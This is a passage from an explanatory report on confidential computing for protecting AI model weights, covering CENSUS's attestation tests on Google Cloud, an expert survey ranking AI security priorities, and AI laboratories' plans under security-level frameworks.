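The reference software also passes all 91 cases in a public test suite, which cover signatures on the manifest, the release decision, renewal, and the treatment of models derived from the original. The processor reports in the tests are certified by made-up authorities rather than by Intel or AMD. A pass therefore shows that the broker's logic works, for example that it rejects a report with the wrong measurement. It does not show whether a real processor keeps its memory private or its signing key secret. The suite also omits the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Siddique calls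 the result a "reference self-test, not independent certification."

OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Azure and Google Cloud. This is better evidence, because it means the software can handle reports from real chips. But OPAQUE ran these tests itself, and a successful exchange does not show what would happen if the machine's owner tried to steal the key.

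Other companies sell key release that doesn't depend on a new standard. Spectro Cloud advertises a joint product in which Fortanix checks the attestation evidence and releases the keys, while Spectro Cloud keeps the GPU servers in the state required to pass that check.

### An outside test on Google's machines

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the Athens security company CENSUS, examines whether a customer could verify both the processor and the GPU of a rented confidential VM. CENSUS tested Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and an H100, which Google was offering to selected customers before general release. It sent the first version of the paper to Google and Intel for comment.

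Intel's service for checking both devices together did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS joined two checks by hand:

1. The customer's program sends a nonce to the VM.
2. The VM creates a key pair and a certificate, and returns an Intel report containing the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
3. The customer's program checks the report, then opens an HTTPS connection and confirms that the server has the same certificate.
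4. The VM obtains the GPU's evidence and sends the result over that connection.

CENSUS concluded that attestation and isolation generally worked as intended. A year later, formal analysis showed that designs of this kind are open to relay attacks if the server's private key leaks.

CENSUS also tried to confirm which software the measurements represented. A hash is informative only if someone can examine the software it was computed from, ideally by building that software from source code and getting the same hash.

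| Component | What CENSUS could confirm |
|---|---|
| VM's start-up software | Some recorded values matched those it had calculated in advance |
| VM firmware | Google's tool could reproduce the measurement, but Google did not publish the source code |
| Intel program that signs the reports | CENSUS rebuilt it from source and got the same hash |
| Intel's TDX module, which isolates the VMs | Intel offered no way to rebuild it |
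| NVIDIA driver | The GPU's report did not cover it, so the CPU's measurements must |

A customer therefore had to trust Google for the firmware and Intel for the TDX module. CENSUS also warned that Intel can derive the key that certifies a server's reports and so could sign a false one, though it considered this unlikely. Six months later, TEE.fail showed that others could also obtain this kind of key, by extracting one from the researchers' own server.

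Another finding applies to Model Vault, because Cohere relies on the same Intel service. CENSUS advises customers to compare the service's verdict with the machine's original report, because otherwise they are trusting the service instead of the hardware. CENSUS found a bug in this process during its tests and reported it to Intel, but did not consider the bug malicious.

Some of the practical problems have become less serious since the test. CENSUS found that a newer NVIDIA driver than the one in the deployment guide crashed the VM, but NVIDIA has since released several supported versions. The agent in Confidential Containers now combines the CPU and GPU evidence itself. Dividing one GPU among several tenants failed in the test, and NVIDIA still does not support it in this mode. CENSUS does not appear to have repeated the evaluation, so its findings about Intel's and Google's software may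 be out of date.

Outside examiners have also looked at Google's Confidential Space, Meta's WhatsApp service and the dstack toolkit. Like CENSUS, they tested particular products or parts of them. None of these tests covered the path of a large encrypted model from upload to a multi-GPU server whose owner wanted to steal it.

### How specialists rank the technology

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists consider confidential computing important but unfinished. The team, mainly from the AI security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND, first interviewed five people from government, industry and non-profit organisations, out of 30 invited. It then held a workshop with 14 experts, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. These experts scored possible projects for importance from 1 to 5.

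The researchers converted the five possible scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging, because the scoring guide described the top score as far more important than the rest. Seven further experts estimated the effort that each project would take, and the researchers counted the projects already under way. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

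The table shows the five most important areas, along with tamper-proof hardware for weights. The spread is the standard deviation on the original five-point scale, so a low number means the experts agreed.

| Area | Importance | Spread | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 1.12 | 0.18 |
| Sharing intelligence about threats with AI laboratories | 46.75 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
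| Permission rules for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing for weights, code and other components | 42.73 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| Tamper-proof hardware for weights | 35.54 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

Confidential computing's exact rank of fourth means little, because it would have ranked first if one expert had raised a score from 4 to 5. That change would add 90 points after conversion, or at least 6.4 to an average over 14 people. The agreement among the experts is more informative, since the spread of their scores was the lowest of the 20 projects for which the paper gives full scores.

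Confidential computing also had the lowest cost-effectiveness of those 20, which could reflect high effort, many existing projects or both. The formula divides credit among everyone already working on a problem, so a low score is mostly a reason not to start another project from scratch. It does not mean that the protection costs more than it is worth to a company with valuable weights.

The experts were also scoring a proposal to develop "secure and production-ready" confidential computing, so a high score does not mean they endorsed current products. Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems and name several obstacles. Companies find it hard to manage keys at scale and to fit attestation into their automated software release process. They lack monitoring tools that work without breaching the protected boundary, and they are unsure how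 to investigate an incident when they cannot look inside the TEE. There are also no common standards for attesting hardware from different makers.

Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits, and the paper recommends more of both. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The conflict is more relevant to the paper's advice about audits than to what it says about confidential computing. However, the paper cites Anthropic's joint work with Pattern Labs, Irregular's former name, as a sign that laboratories want confidential computing, and that example is not independent of the authors.

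### What laboratories plan and what security levels require

Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI chips, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. They also describe projects by Microsoft and OpenAI on Azure, and by Amazon and Anthropic on AWS, to bring confidential computing into production inference. These proposals, policies and unfinished projects do not establish that any of these laboratories already protects its most valuable weights this way whenever they are in use.

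The joint projects concentrate on inference, which Google DeepMind considered the easier place to start. Shah and colleagues add that finished weights are probably an attacker's most immediate target and that private inference protects the user's prompt as well as the model. Starting with inference therefore makes sense for a model provider, but it does less for a data owner, whose records are exposed mainly during training. Gekker and colleagues list confidential fine-tuning and pre-training among the projects that still need work.

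Protected inference also leaves models open to attacks that require no access to the server. Shah and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered approximate weights, or details of a model's design, by sending it many queries. A thief can also train a new model on the answers. A TEE would process those queries like any others, so the provider has to detect and limit them separately.

Published security levels require more protection than most services on sale provide. RAND's standard for the most valuable models, for example, includes protection against physical attack. Anthropic grades its models by AI Safety Levels (ASL), and Gekker and colleagues say that laboratories' safety policies require stronger controls, possibly including confidential computing, from ASL-4 upwards. Work on a standard for the highest security level, SL-5, is still under way.

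Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a company had met any of these levels. Gekker and colleagues write that regulators and other organisations still lack practical ways to check compliance with AI security standards. Attestation could provide part of the proof, but it could not rule out that the company had an unprotected copy on another server.
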